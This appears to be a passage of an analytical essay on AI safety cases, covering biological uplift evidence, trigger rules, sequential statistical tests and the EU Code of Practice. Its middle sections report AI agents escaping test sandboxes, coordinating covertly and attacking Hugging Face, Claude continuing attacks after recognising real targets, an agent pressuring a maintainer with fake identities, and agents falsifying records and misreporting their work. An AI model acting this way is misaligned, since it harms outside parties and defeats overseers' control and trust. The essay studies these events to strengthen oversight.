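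In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence for the November decision. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in a biology scenario, 13 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision, but asks what higher number would have changed it.

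The baseline is a further problem, because these figures for work without the model are opinions. The forecasts for the Hong trial suggest how wrong such opinions can be. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises the related concern that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the previous model's evaluations, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

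Once a developer accepts that its model gives uplift, its safety case depends on its safeguards, and different discoveries can defeat it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For those conversations, the gap undercut the argument from safeguards whether or not anybody misused them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the disclosure also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from known weapons, though to no higher than "low".

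### Different meanings of "uplift"

People use "uplift" for several comparisons, and a safety case can go wrong by treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

| Where people look for uplift | What the model would improve | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Experts' score for the plan | Much higher with Claude 4 models |
| Single laboratory task | Chance of completing it | Multiplied by about 1.4, but possibly no benefit |
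| Core sequence | Chance of completing all three tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
| Real attack | Chance that an attacker causes mass harm | No direct measurement |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines the cyberattack template, whose top claim of no unacceptable risk rests partly on the claim that the model "would not uplift threat actors" in any realistic setting. This supporting claim is universal, since it covers every attacker and every realistic setting. A trial like Hong's measures the average effect on a group of beginners in one laboratory, and that average could be close to zero even if a few people gained a great deal. Hong and colleagues looked for subgroups that benefited more and found none, but they could check this only for cell culture, because nothing else had enough successes.

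Evidence about beginners also doesn't carry over to experts, or the reverse. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education. In September 2026 it said that Opus 4 had not been capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user do dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Both statements can be true, since an explanation that a beginner needs may be useless to a virologist. But a developer who wrote "no uplift" in the safety case after establishing only the claim about skilled users would be overlooking beginners.

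The same article describes a scientist who used Claude in May 2026 to prepare a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. It has banned the accounts behind the biological cases in its report. This case is not evidence about whether models help novices, because the user was a scientist. It would show uplift for skilled users only if someone knew what the scientist could have done without Claude.

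A ratio can also mislead if the safety case has to limit the number of attacks. If 10% of unaided people succeed, a ratio of 1.4 adds 40 successes for every 1,000 people who try. If one in a million succeeds unaided, the same ratio adds 0.0004 successes per 1,000. The developer therefore needs to estimate p₀ and how many people would try, as well as the ratio.

The baseline can shift too. Anthropic designed the ASL-3 filters to stop help beyond what was possible without any large language model. A developer might instead compare each new model with the previous one, or with its competitors' models. If five successive models each raise the success rate by 20% over the one before, each stays under a limit of k = 1.25, but the fifth makes success about two and a half times as likely as it was before the first.

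## Containment claims and risk ratings after the AI agent incidents of 2026

"No significant uplift" is a claim about what people can do with a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people or organisations during tests of the agents' hacking ability, although nobody had intended this. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work through a long task without a person directing each step.

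Developers make at least three kinds of claim about agents under test. "They cannot reach outside systems" is a universal claim about test runs, and "they rarely exceed their instructions" is a rate claim. "The overall risk from misalignment is low" is a rating in words that covers anything harmful a model might do against its developer's intentions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI switched off its usual filters for a hacking test to measure its agents' full ability. For safety, it relied on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment designed to keep the agent away from the public internet and the company's own systems. OpenAI also intended to isolate the agents from one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

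Both kinds of isolation failed. The agents reached the internet and broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

One confirmed breach refutes the claim "no agent in these tests can reach an outside system", just as one pass refuted the school bus rule. OpenAI's August technical report shows that the company had counterexamples well before the attack.

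| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices some forbidden access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a hacking test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
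| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a different route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the attack |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. How seriously to take those signals depended on the form of the containment claim. OpenAI had switched off the filters assuming that the agents could not get out, so the first breach removed its reason for thinking the tests safe. If it had assumed only that agents rarely get out, letting a test continue after a minor breach might have been reasonable.

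The repairs of early July, like Waymo's first fix, dealt only with the faults that staff had found. They did not ensure that agents couldn't get out.

### Model and surroundings

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data.

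Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that supplied the tests. Neither company knew this until the review.

Containment depends on both the model and its environment. Let B(m, e) mean that model m in environment e reaches an outside system. A containment claim has the form ¬B(m, e) for a particular model and environment, and it can fail because people were wrong about either one. The Claude breaches refuted Anthropic's containment claim as thoroughly as the Hugging Face attack refuted OpenAI's, but they revealed little about what Claude could do, because the connection was already open and Claude used only basic techniques once it was outside.

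OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The company's containment claim therefore depended on a capability-absence claim, that no model under test could find a way through the barriers. This was a weak foundation because the test was meant to measure how well the models could find and exploit such flaws, and the claim already assumed a limit on that ability.

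Closing the connection, and checking that it is closed, would restore Anthropic's argument for the same models. OpenAI, by contrast, needs new evidence for each more capable model, because barriers that held against one model may not hold against the next.

Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. That is a fair description of how Claude got onto the internet, but a less fair one of what happened afterwards. In all four runs that affected one of the organisations, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful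 sign about newer models but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled incidents.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

The same incidents alone cannot show whether agents *rarely* exceed their instructions, because estimating a rate requires defining what counts as exceeding them and counting the opportunities to do so.

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them, which is not rare. According to METR, agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, so their actions fit the definition. But the agents read one another's messages and worked together, so their actions were not independent events, just as the three core meltdowns at Fukushima were not. The figure of 700 is therefore the size of one incident and a poor guide to how often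 such incidents start.

METR's evidence is also limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the report.

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are a rate of about one in 23,500. If only the four runs in which Claude knowingly continued against a real system count as exceeding its instructions, the rate is about one in 35,000. Both rates could be misleadingly low, because Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had a working internet connection. If only 1,000 did, six would be 0.6% of the runs in which Claude could have attacked anyone outside.

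AISI's *Incident Report* gives a much higher rate under different conditions. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July, using seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given every agent internet access, so no agent escaped its sandbox and the incident doesn't refute a containment claim.

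| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

These runs weren't fully independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files an earlier one had left. Still, the results rule out "rarely" for Mythos 5 *in this test* on almost any reading of the word.

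AISI says that it cannot yet estimate the rate in ordinary use. The agents' task was to break into a system, which most customers don't ask for. AISI had switched off the filters that developers apply to public versions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet. Each of these conditions probably raised the rate, though nobody has measured by how much.

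In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the software and instructions from its public products. This suggests that a model's surroundings matter a lot, but the remaining rate depends on the starting rate. A hundredfold reduction from AISI's 8%, if it applied there, would leave about one run in 1,200, or roughly 820 in every million. With enough users, a developer could truthfully call such events rare even if one happened every day.

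OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. The impossible tasks may not have been rare. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. AISI's incident, less than two weeks after the attack ended, also involved a very hard task, persistent agents and messages between them. Two cases don't establish a rate, but they suggest that these conditions occur together more often than OpenAI implies.

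### Ratings in words

Anthropic's system cards rated the risk from misalignment "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The dates alone don't show that the summer's incidents caused the change. A developer might raise its risk rating because the new model is more capable, because people will use it with less supervision, because earlier evidence turned out to be weaker than it seemed, or because the words now mean something different. Readers need the developer's stated reason to tell which premise changed. In August, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known biological and chemical weapons because it had discovered a specific gap in its filters.

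No single event could strictly refute a rating of "very low", because the rating has no number. Suppose one reader takes it to mean at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe, and another at most 1 in 100. Both would expect a year without a catastrophe, so such a year would reveal almost nothing about which limit was right. A catastrophe would make everyone reject the first limit and most people reject the second, but by then the rating would have failed at its purpose.

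Smaller incidents can help test the rating only if somebody estimates how often they would lead to something worse, as nuclear engineers do with precursors. If three incidents like those of July happen each year, and one in 1,000 such incidents leads to catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 3 in 1,000. That is 30 times the first reader's limit but well within the second's. Without such an estimate, a defender of the rating can say July's incidents fell far short of catastrophe, a critic can call them warnings of one, and both claims are consistent with a "low" rating.

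An event can still undercut a rating by refuting one of the reasons for it. If a developer rates the risk "very low" partly because its tests are isolated from the internet, a breach of that isolation removes that reason. Outsiders can check this only if the developer publishes its reasons. Even without a number, a move from "very low" to "low" shows that the developer now considers the risk higher than it did for the earlier model.

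### How the developers revised their arguments

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training. Anthropic later decided to delay the first stage of training new advanced models by six weeks, but said this decision was independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

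AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. It had judged the risk of access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It also concluded that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test it. This separates the first claim from the second, since a sandbox that works only because agents rarely try to leave offers no protection when one does.

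OpenAI made the largest changes. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also extended automated monitoring to more of its research, which requires an estimated 20% more computing for the monitored activity. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive an alert about a serious security breach and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

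The new rule about alerts may matter more than the extra monitoring, because it requires somebody to show that continuing after an alert is safe. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert on 27 June had already led staff to the test, and they let it run. Under the old practice, a test could continue unless somebody decided that stopping it was necessary.

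In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Querying a chatbot is far less serious than breaking into a company, but it refuted the containment claim again, after two months of repairs. OpenAI also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in planned tests it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI based that decision on a comparison of two models, so it didn't require a containment failure.

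IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that on 29 September, OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before starting reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the training. The managers in charge of the training would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. These checks are useful, but the reviewers would all work for the company that wants to train the model.

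The proposal covers only this stage of training, not the use of models inside or outside the company. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceding that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz doubts the plan would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

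By November OpenAI had begun using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the Hugging Face incident showed why the company shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI now favours training its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out of the sandboxes. It also relies on monitoring and training models to behave well, so that one failure need not lead to harm.

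An agent that can escape may also be good at hiding what it did, so these layers may fail together, as Fukushima's backup generators did. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined, though OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can "reliably" monitor a model's behaviour. As with claims about cyberattacks, "reliably" needs a number. OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of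 how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. A model could therefore become considerably more capable without crossing a limit defined by perplexity alone.

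## Trigger rules that follow from the form of the claim

An alert on 27 June 2026 led OpenAI's staff to a hacking test, which they let continue. Two weeks later, agents in such tests broke into Hugging Face. Companies can decide in advance how to respond to events like that alert by writing trigger rules, which list the events that require people to reopen a safety case. They then re-examine the argument, and the developer has to show that its conclusion still holds. Which events belong in the rule depends on the form of the claim.

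### The cases compared

| Claim | Form | What defeats it | What to check first | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars stop for stopped school buses | Universal | One pass | Whether the bus's signals were on | The low crash rate |
| Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers | Comparative | Too many crashes, or a much lower human rate | Whether both counts cover the same roads and kinds of crash | The claim that the cars seldom crash |
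| Core damage occurs at most once in 10,000 reactor-years | Rate | Too many accidents | What counts as one accident | A claim with a higher limit |
| A model rarely answers dangerous requests harmfully | Rate | Too many harmful answers | Whether the answers are independent and really harmful | A claim with a higher limit |
| A model cannot turn an amateur into a capable hacker | Capability-absence | One success by a method in the stated class | The model's version, the methods and the AI's contribution | The claim that safeguards prevent misuse |
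| A model lacks stealth or situational awareness, so it cannot scheme | Compound | Severe harm from scheming | What counts as severe | The claim that it lacks one of the abilities |
| A model gives novices no significant uplift | Comparative | A large enough gap between people with and without it | How many succeed unaided | The claim that most novices fail |
| Agents under test cannot reach outside systems | Universal | One breach | Whether the system was really outside | The claim that agents rarely exceed their instructions |

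The table leaves out findings that undercut a claim without showing it to be false, such as a tsunami that exposes a mistake in a calculated frequency. These findings also need triggers.

### A rule for each form

Reviewers should reopen a universal claim after one verified counterexample, because one is enough to make the claim false, however good the rest of the record is. Verifying a reported counterexample takes time, so the rule should also set a deadline. If nobody has shown by then that the report is mistaken, reviewers should treat it as genuine. Otherwise a company could keep relying on a false claim by investigating slowly.

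The same rule applies to a capability-absence claim once the demonstration has passed the checks on version, method and reproducibility. But the claim also needs a trigger that doesn't depend on a successful demonstration. When somebody publishes attack software that only a skilled group had before, the class of methods E grows, and reviewers should reopen the case even if nobody has tried the software on the model.

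A rate claim needs a threshold, fixed in advance, for the number of harms that would be too improbable if the claim were true. The Poisson test used for driverless cars gives that number. The claim also needs a list of the assumptions behind the rate. Many of these are universal claims, such as that the pharmacy chatbot's checking program recognises every dangerous dose, or that no wave higher than 6 metres will reach the plant. One verified exception to such an assumption should reopen the rate claim, even if the number of harms is well below the threshold.

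A comparative claim can become false without any change in the system. If human drivers became much safer, Waymo's advantage would shrink while its cars drove exactly as before. Reviewers should therefore reopen the case when they get new evidence about either side of the comparison, and should set a date after which the baseline needs measuring again. When harms occur on both sides, the way they divide gives a simple test. If the claim allows the new system at most *k* times the harm rate of the old one, and their exposures are E₁ and E₀, then the chance that any given harm came from the new system is at most

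kE₁ / (kE₁ + E₀).

Suppose the pharmacy claims that a new version of its chatbot gives dangerous doses no more often than the old one, so *k* is 1, and each version has given the same number of answers. If the claim is true, the new version should account for about half the dangerous doses or fewer. Out of 12 dangerous doses, the chance that ten or more came from the new version is then at most 1.9%, so a split that uneven would be a good reason to reopen the claim.

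For a compound claim, the trigger depends on the structure of the argument. If the conclusion needs both A *and* B, the failure of either should reopen it. If it needs only A *or* B, the argument still holds when A fails, but reviewers should check at once whether whatever hid that failure could also be hiding a failure of B. In the scheming example, this possibility lowered confidence in the safety case from 95% to 47% (both figures are invented). The premise that connects the parts to the conclusion needs its own trigger, because no test of the model can show that it is false.

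### When people report only some harms

Companies often learn of only a fraction of the harms, so a count threshold has to allow for unreported ones. The pharmacy's rate claim was at most one dangerous dose in 100,000 answers, which allows ten a month if the chatbot gives a million answers. If customers report one in five, the company should expect two reports a month at the highest rate allowed, and it has to choose how many should trigger a review.

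| Reports in a month that trigger a review | Chance of a review at the highest rate allowed | Chance of a review at three times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 85% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 71% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 55% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 39% |

A trigger at six reports rarely gives a false alarm, but in any one month it misses a tripled rate 45% of the time. If the company could count every dangerous dose, it would expect ten a month at the limit. A trigger at 18 would then give a false alarm 1.4% of the time and catch a tripled rate 99% of the time. Under-reporting makes a tripled rate much harder to detect, even though the company knows the reporting rate exactly and has allowed for it.

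Counting reports over a longer period restores some of the ability to detect an increase. Over two months, a trigger set at nine reports gives a false alarm 2.1% of the time and detects a tripled rate about 84% of the time. But by then the chatbot would have given about 60 dangerous doses instead of 30.

In practice, the company would also be unsure of the reporting rate. If customers report only one dangerous dose in ten, a trigger at six reports catches a tripled rate of dangerous doses 8% of the time. If a newspaper story makes customers twice as likely to report as the company assumed, the false-alarm rate rises from 1.7% to 21%.

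Researchers who monitor vaccines have met this problem. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American system that uses electronic health records, tested its methods on two kinds of whooping cough vaccine. The older kind seemed to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, the opposite of what the researchers expected from earlier studies. They found that recorded seizures had changed strongly over time, most likely because data collection had improved. Comparing two versions of a chatbot that are in use at the same time avoids this problem, because a reporting rate that is the same for both doesn't affect each version's share of the reports.

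Underreporting affects universal claims differently, because one report is enough to refute "never" and nobody has to estimate how many harms went unreported. But if customers report one dangerous dose in five, the company will miss a single dangerous dose 80% of the time, so a clean record may only mean that nobody complained. The cameras on Austin's school buses are valuable because they film illegal passes whether or not anyone complains.

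### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

The 1.7% false-alarm rate is for one month. If the company applies the same trigger every month, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% over a year and 63% over five years, even if the true rate never exceeds the limit.

Adding up all the reports since launch and testing the total each month doesn't solve this. If the measurements follow a bell curve, testing at a 5% cut-off after each of five equal batches gives about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary test as data arrive is certain to reject a true claim eventually. This happens because the total fluctuates by chance and, with enough checks, will cross the cut-off.

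One remedy is to fix the total chance of a false alarm and divide it among the planned checks, a method statisticians call alpha spending. If the pharmacy accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, it can allot about 0.4% to each month, which raises the trigger from six reports to about seven. However, the higher trigger catches a tripled rate only 39% of the time in any one month.

Sequential tests, which statisticians designed for data that arrive gradually, usually do better. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains how to apply the classic one, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to counts of harm from medicines. The tester compares the claimed limit with a specific higher rate and updates the likelihood ratio with each new report. If the higher rate is three times the limit, the ratio after N reports is

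L = 3ᴺ × e⁻²ᵐ,

where *m* is the number of reports expected so far at the limit. Each report triples L, and time without reports shrinks it. The company reopens the case if L reaches a threshold, say 60.

L is like the money of a gambler who starts with one pound and bets against the claim. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, so the chance that the gambler's money *ever* reaches 60 pounds is at most one in 60, or 1.7%. The company can therefore check L after every answer for years and still have no more than a 1.7% chance of a false alarm in total.

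For the chatbot, L reaches 60 if four reports arrive within the first 75,000 answers, or six within about 620,000. By the end of the first million answers, eight reports are needed, compared with six under the simple monthly trigger. If the true rate is three times the limit, the sequential test takes between 1.6 and 2 million answers on average to raise the alarm. The monthly trigger takes about 1.8 million, so the sequential test is about as fast, and it raises far fewer false alarms.

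Its weakness is that the company has to choose the higher rate. A test designed to detect a rate three times the limit may never detect one that is only one and a half times the limit, because L then tends to shrink. The maximised version, MaxSPRT, uses whichever higher rate fits the data best at each look. This favours the alternative, so analysts need a stricter threshold. According to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, they calculate this threshold before surveillance begins, from the number of looks planned and the amount of data expected at each.

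These calculations also assume that old data stay the same. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the "anchoring assumption" and examines what to do when it fails. The assumption can easily fail for AI. Anthropic discovered its agents' attacks on three organisations by reviewing old records that had seemed clean.

Sequential methods are well established in medicine, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) says that nobody has yet applied the modern versions to judging whether the evidence for governing an AI system is still sufficient. Zhou and colleagues adapt them to audits in which the testers choose each new case after seeing the earlier results. They test the claim that the system performs well enough on every reasonably large group of inputs. Because this claim covers every group but concerns the average within each, refuting it takes one group with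 a low enough average, not just one bad answer. In their experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. But passing the audit shows robustness only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any bad group that exists, and Zhou and colleagues warn against overclaiming when the auditor is weak.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, already links field events to claims by requiring safety performance indicators. Each indicator belongs to a particular claim in the safety case and compares a measurement with a threshold. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that crossing the threshold means the claim is false, but staying within it doesn't mean the claim is true.

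This is the asymmetry Popper described, and it holds exactly for a universal claim but is too strong for a rate claim. If the claim is that no car passes a stopped school bus, the threshold is zero, so one pass refutes it. Six reports in a month don't prove that the chatbot exceeds its limit, because a chatbot right at the limit would produce at least that many in 1.7% of months. A developer could avoid this problem by making the claim about the count itself, for example that customers will report no more than five dangerous doses next month. Six reports would then refute the claim even if they were due to bad luck, and readers would learn less from it about how safe the chatbot is.

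A threshold's false-alarm rate therefore matters, and a natural choice of threshold can make it high. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects indicators to the safety case for an aircraft that taxis by itself. The safety target is one excursion off the side of the runway per million taxi operations, and the indicator allows at most one excursion in a million operations. If the true rate is exactly on target, there is a 26% chance of two or more excursions in a million operations, so the indicator would often give a false alarm for an acceptable aircraft. Having many indicators makes the problem worse. With 20 independent indicators, each with a monthly false-alarm rate of 1.7%, at least one would give a false alarm in 28% of months.

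Denney and Pai have a good answer to the opposite problem, a claim that becomes false before anybody is hurt. Their safety case models how accidents happen and the barriers meant to prevent them. One barrier switches off the camera-based steering when the steering malfunctions. In an invented example, this barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. The operators then relax it to get more aircraft through, and it fails in four of the next ten taxi operations. The combined results lower its estimated reliability from 75% to 71%. The estimated probability of a runway excursion rises by about half but stays in the same risk category. When the operators also let the emergency brakes engage later, the probability rises to about 15 times the original figure and exceeds the safety target, although no aircraft has left the runway.

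In this example, measurements can refute the claims about the barriers long before counting excursions could refute the claim about excursions. The estimate is only as good as the accident model, as Fukushima showed, and a barrier nobody thought of has no indicator. Denney and Pai acknowledge that people may reasonably doubt such figures for rare events. But the ratio of the new risk to the old depends less on the exact figures, and they suggest watching its trend.

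Ratiu and colleagues identify other ways indicators might fail. An indicator may miss most violations of its claim, and a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an indicator. Warnings may come too late, engineers may not find the cause, and the response may not work. They therefore propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. One detects accidents that happened with no warning from the lower-level indicators. Another detects new violations that arrive before engineers have finished analysing the old ones. A third detects responses that fail to stop further violations.

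The last of these would have shown OpenAI, three days before the attack on Hugging Face, that its sandbox repairs were inadequate. Waymo's passes after its software fix would also have crossed such a threshold. Ratiu and colleagues presented their list as a starting point and had not yet tested it on a real fleet.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet some of their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers the most advanced models. It requires developers that sign up to give the EU's AI Office a report justifying why each model's risks are acceptable, and to describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. If a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined"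 the justification, it must carry out a full new risk assessment and update the report.

The Code gives five examples of such grounds: one of the conditions listed in advance has been met; the model has changed, for example through further training or access to new tools; people are using it differently; there have been serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one; or developments have cast doubt on the tests or shown the risk assessment to be inaccurate.

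This list covers much of what the cases require. It includes undercutting defeaters, such as the discovery that a test doesn't resemble real use, so a developer can't wait for somebody to be hurt. It also includes near misses, and an accident with one company's model can count against another's. A developer that deliberately changes a model already on the market must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also normally update the report every six months.

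But the Code groups events by their seriousness and by what has changed, not by the form of the claim. A serious incident might refute a claim that something never happens and be expected under a claim about a rate, yet the Code treats both cases the same. A harmless counterexample to a universal claim might not look like an incident. The word "materially" leaves the developer to judge how much an event matters, usually when the developer has most to lose from an unfavourable answer.

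The Code's rules on capabilities come closest to following the form of a claim. Developers must define measurable levels of risk, normally in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. The claim that a model is below that level is a capability-absence claim, so one sound demonstration of the capability would refute it. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that missed some of what a model can do.

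A developer could put trigger rules into its report without any change to the Code, by listing them among the conditions under which the justification would fail. For each claim, it could state the form, the event or count that would reopen the case, and the assumptions the claim relies on. But the Code doesn't require these conditions to be measurable, as it does for levels of risk. A condition such as "evidence of significantly greater risk than expected" might satisfy the wording, but it would give a reviewer almost nothing to check. Outsiders would have even less to check, because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries of these reports, and only where necessary.

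### False alarms, vague claims and narrowed claims

Single-event rules may cause too many false alarms. Suppose the pharmacy receives 500 mistaken reports of dangerous doses in a year, and its reviewers wrongly confirm one such report in 1,000. There is a 39% chance that they wrongly confirm at least one and reopen a true claim. A second check with the same error rate would reduce this to about 0.05% if its errors were independent of the first check's. Good verification therefore matters much more for universal claims than for rate claims, where one mistaken report seldom changes the result.

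Genuine counterexamples can also be too frequent for each one to reopen the safety case. Waymo's cars passed school buses in Austin about 1.5 times a week in the autumn of 2025, and reopening the case every week would have achieved little. Once a case is open, reviewers can add later events to the same investigation, but they still need to check whether the cause is the same. The pass in January had a different cause. If counterexamples continue indefinitely, the developer should give up the universal claim and argue openly that a certain rate is acceptable. That may be the right claim for the school buses, but a regulator and the public should get the chance to reject it.

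A more serious worry is that developers will respond by making claims that are hard to refute. A company that fears six reports a month can raise its limit from one dangerous dose in 100,000 answers to one in 10,000. It would then expect 20 reports a month at the limit, so six would look excellent. It can also avoid numbers and call the risk "low".

Reviewers can counter this by asking how long it would take to discover that a claim was false. For the chatbot's original claim, the sequential test would detect a tripled rate after fewer than 2 million answers on average. If the claim is that a model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, nobody would ever discover that it was false by counting catastrophes. Some important claims unavoidably have this problem, and developers should have to support them with claims that could fail sooner, such as that the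 model lacks a particular ability or that nothing can leave the sandbox. Reviewers should also give a developer more freedom in return for a stronger claim, because if they only punished refuted claims, developers would do best to claim as little as possible.

A company can also quietly narrow a claim after an event. If it excludes every condition in which something went wrong, it will always have a perfect record, so Popper's demand that people test a revised theory afresh should apply to narrowed safety claims. If the pharmacy restricts its promise to doses written in digits, its earlier answers in digits are weak evidence for the new promise, because it chose the restriction after seeing where the failure was. The new promise needs evidence from answers given after the change.

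Narrowing a claim is reasonable if the company also narrows the use. When Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, the company stopped driving on freeways, so a claim limited to other roads would still have covered everything its cars did. But if the pharmacy limited its promise to doses written in digits while the chatbot kept writing doses in words, customers would face the same danger and no claim would cover it.

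The EU's Code makes quiet changes harder by requiring each updated report to have a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why it changed. Keeping the refuted claim in that record, next to the event that refuted it, would let readers see how many times the developer had weakened its claim.

### Reopening a case and halting use

Reopening a safety case depends on whether its argument still holds, but halting use depends on the consequences of continuing. A system can be safe enough to use even after a claim about it is refuted, and a danger that calls for an immediate stop can go unnoticed while the claim still stands. The EU's Code handles the two decisions separately. Its rules on updating reports set out when to repeat the risk assessment, and a different measure requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary if its risks aren't acceptable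 or soon won't be.

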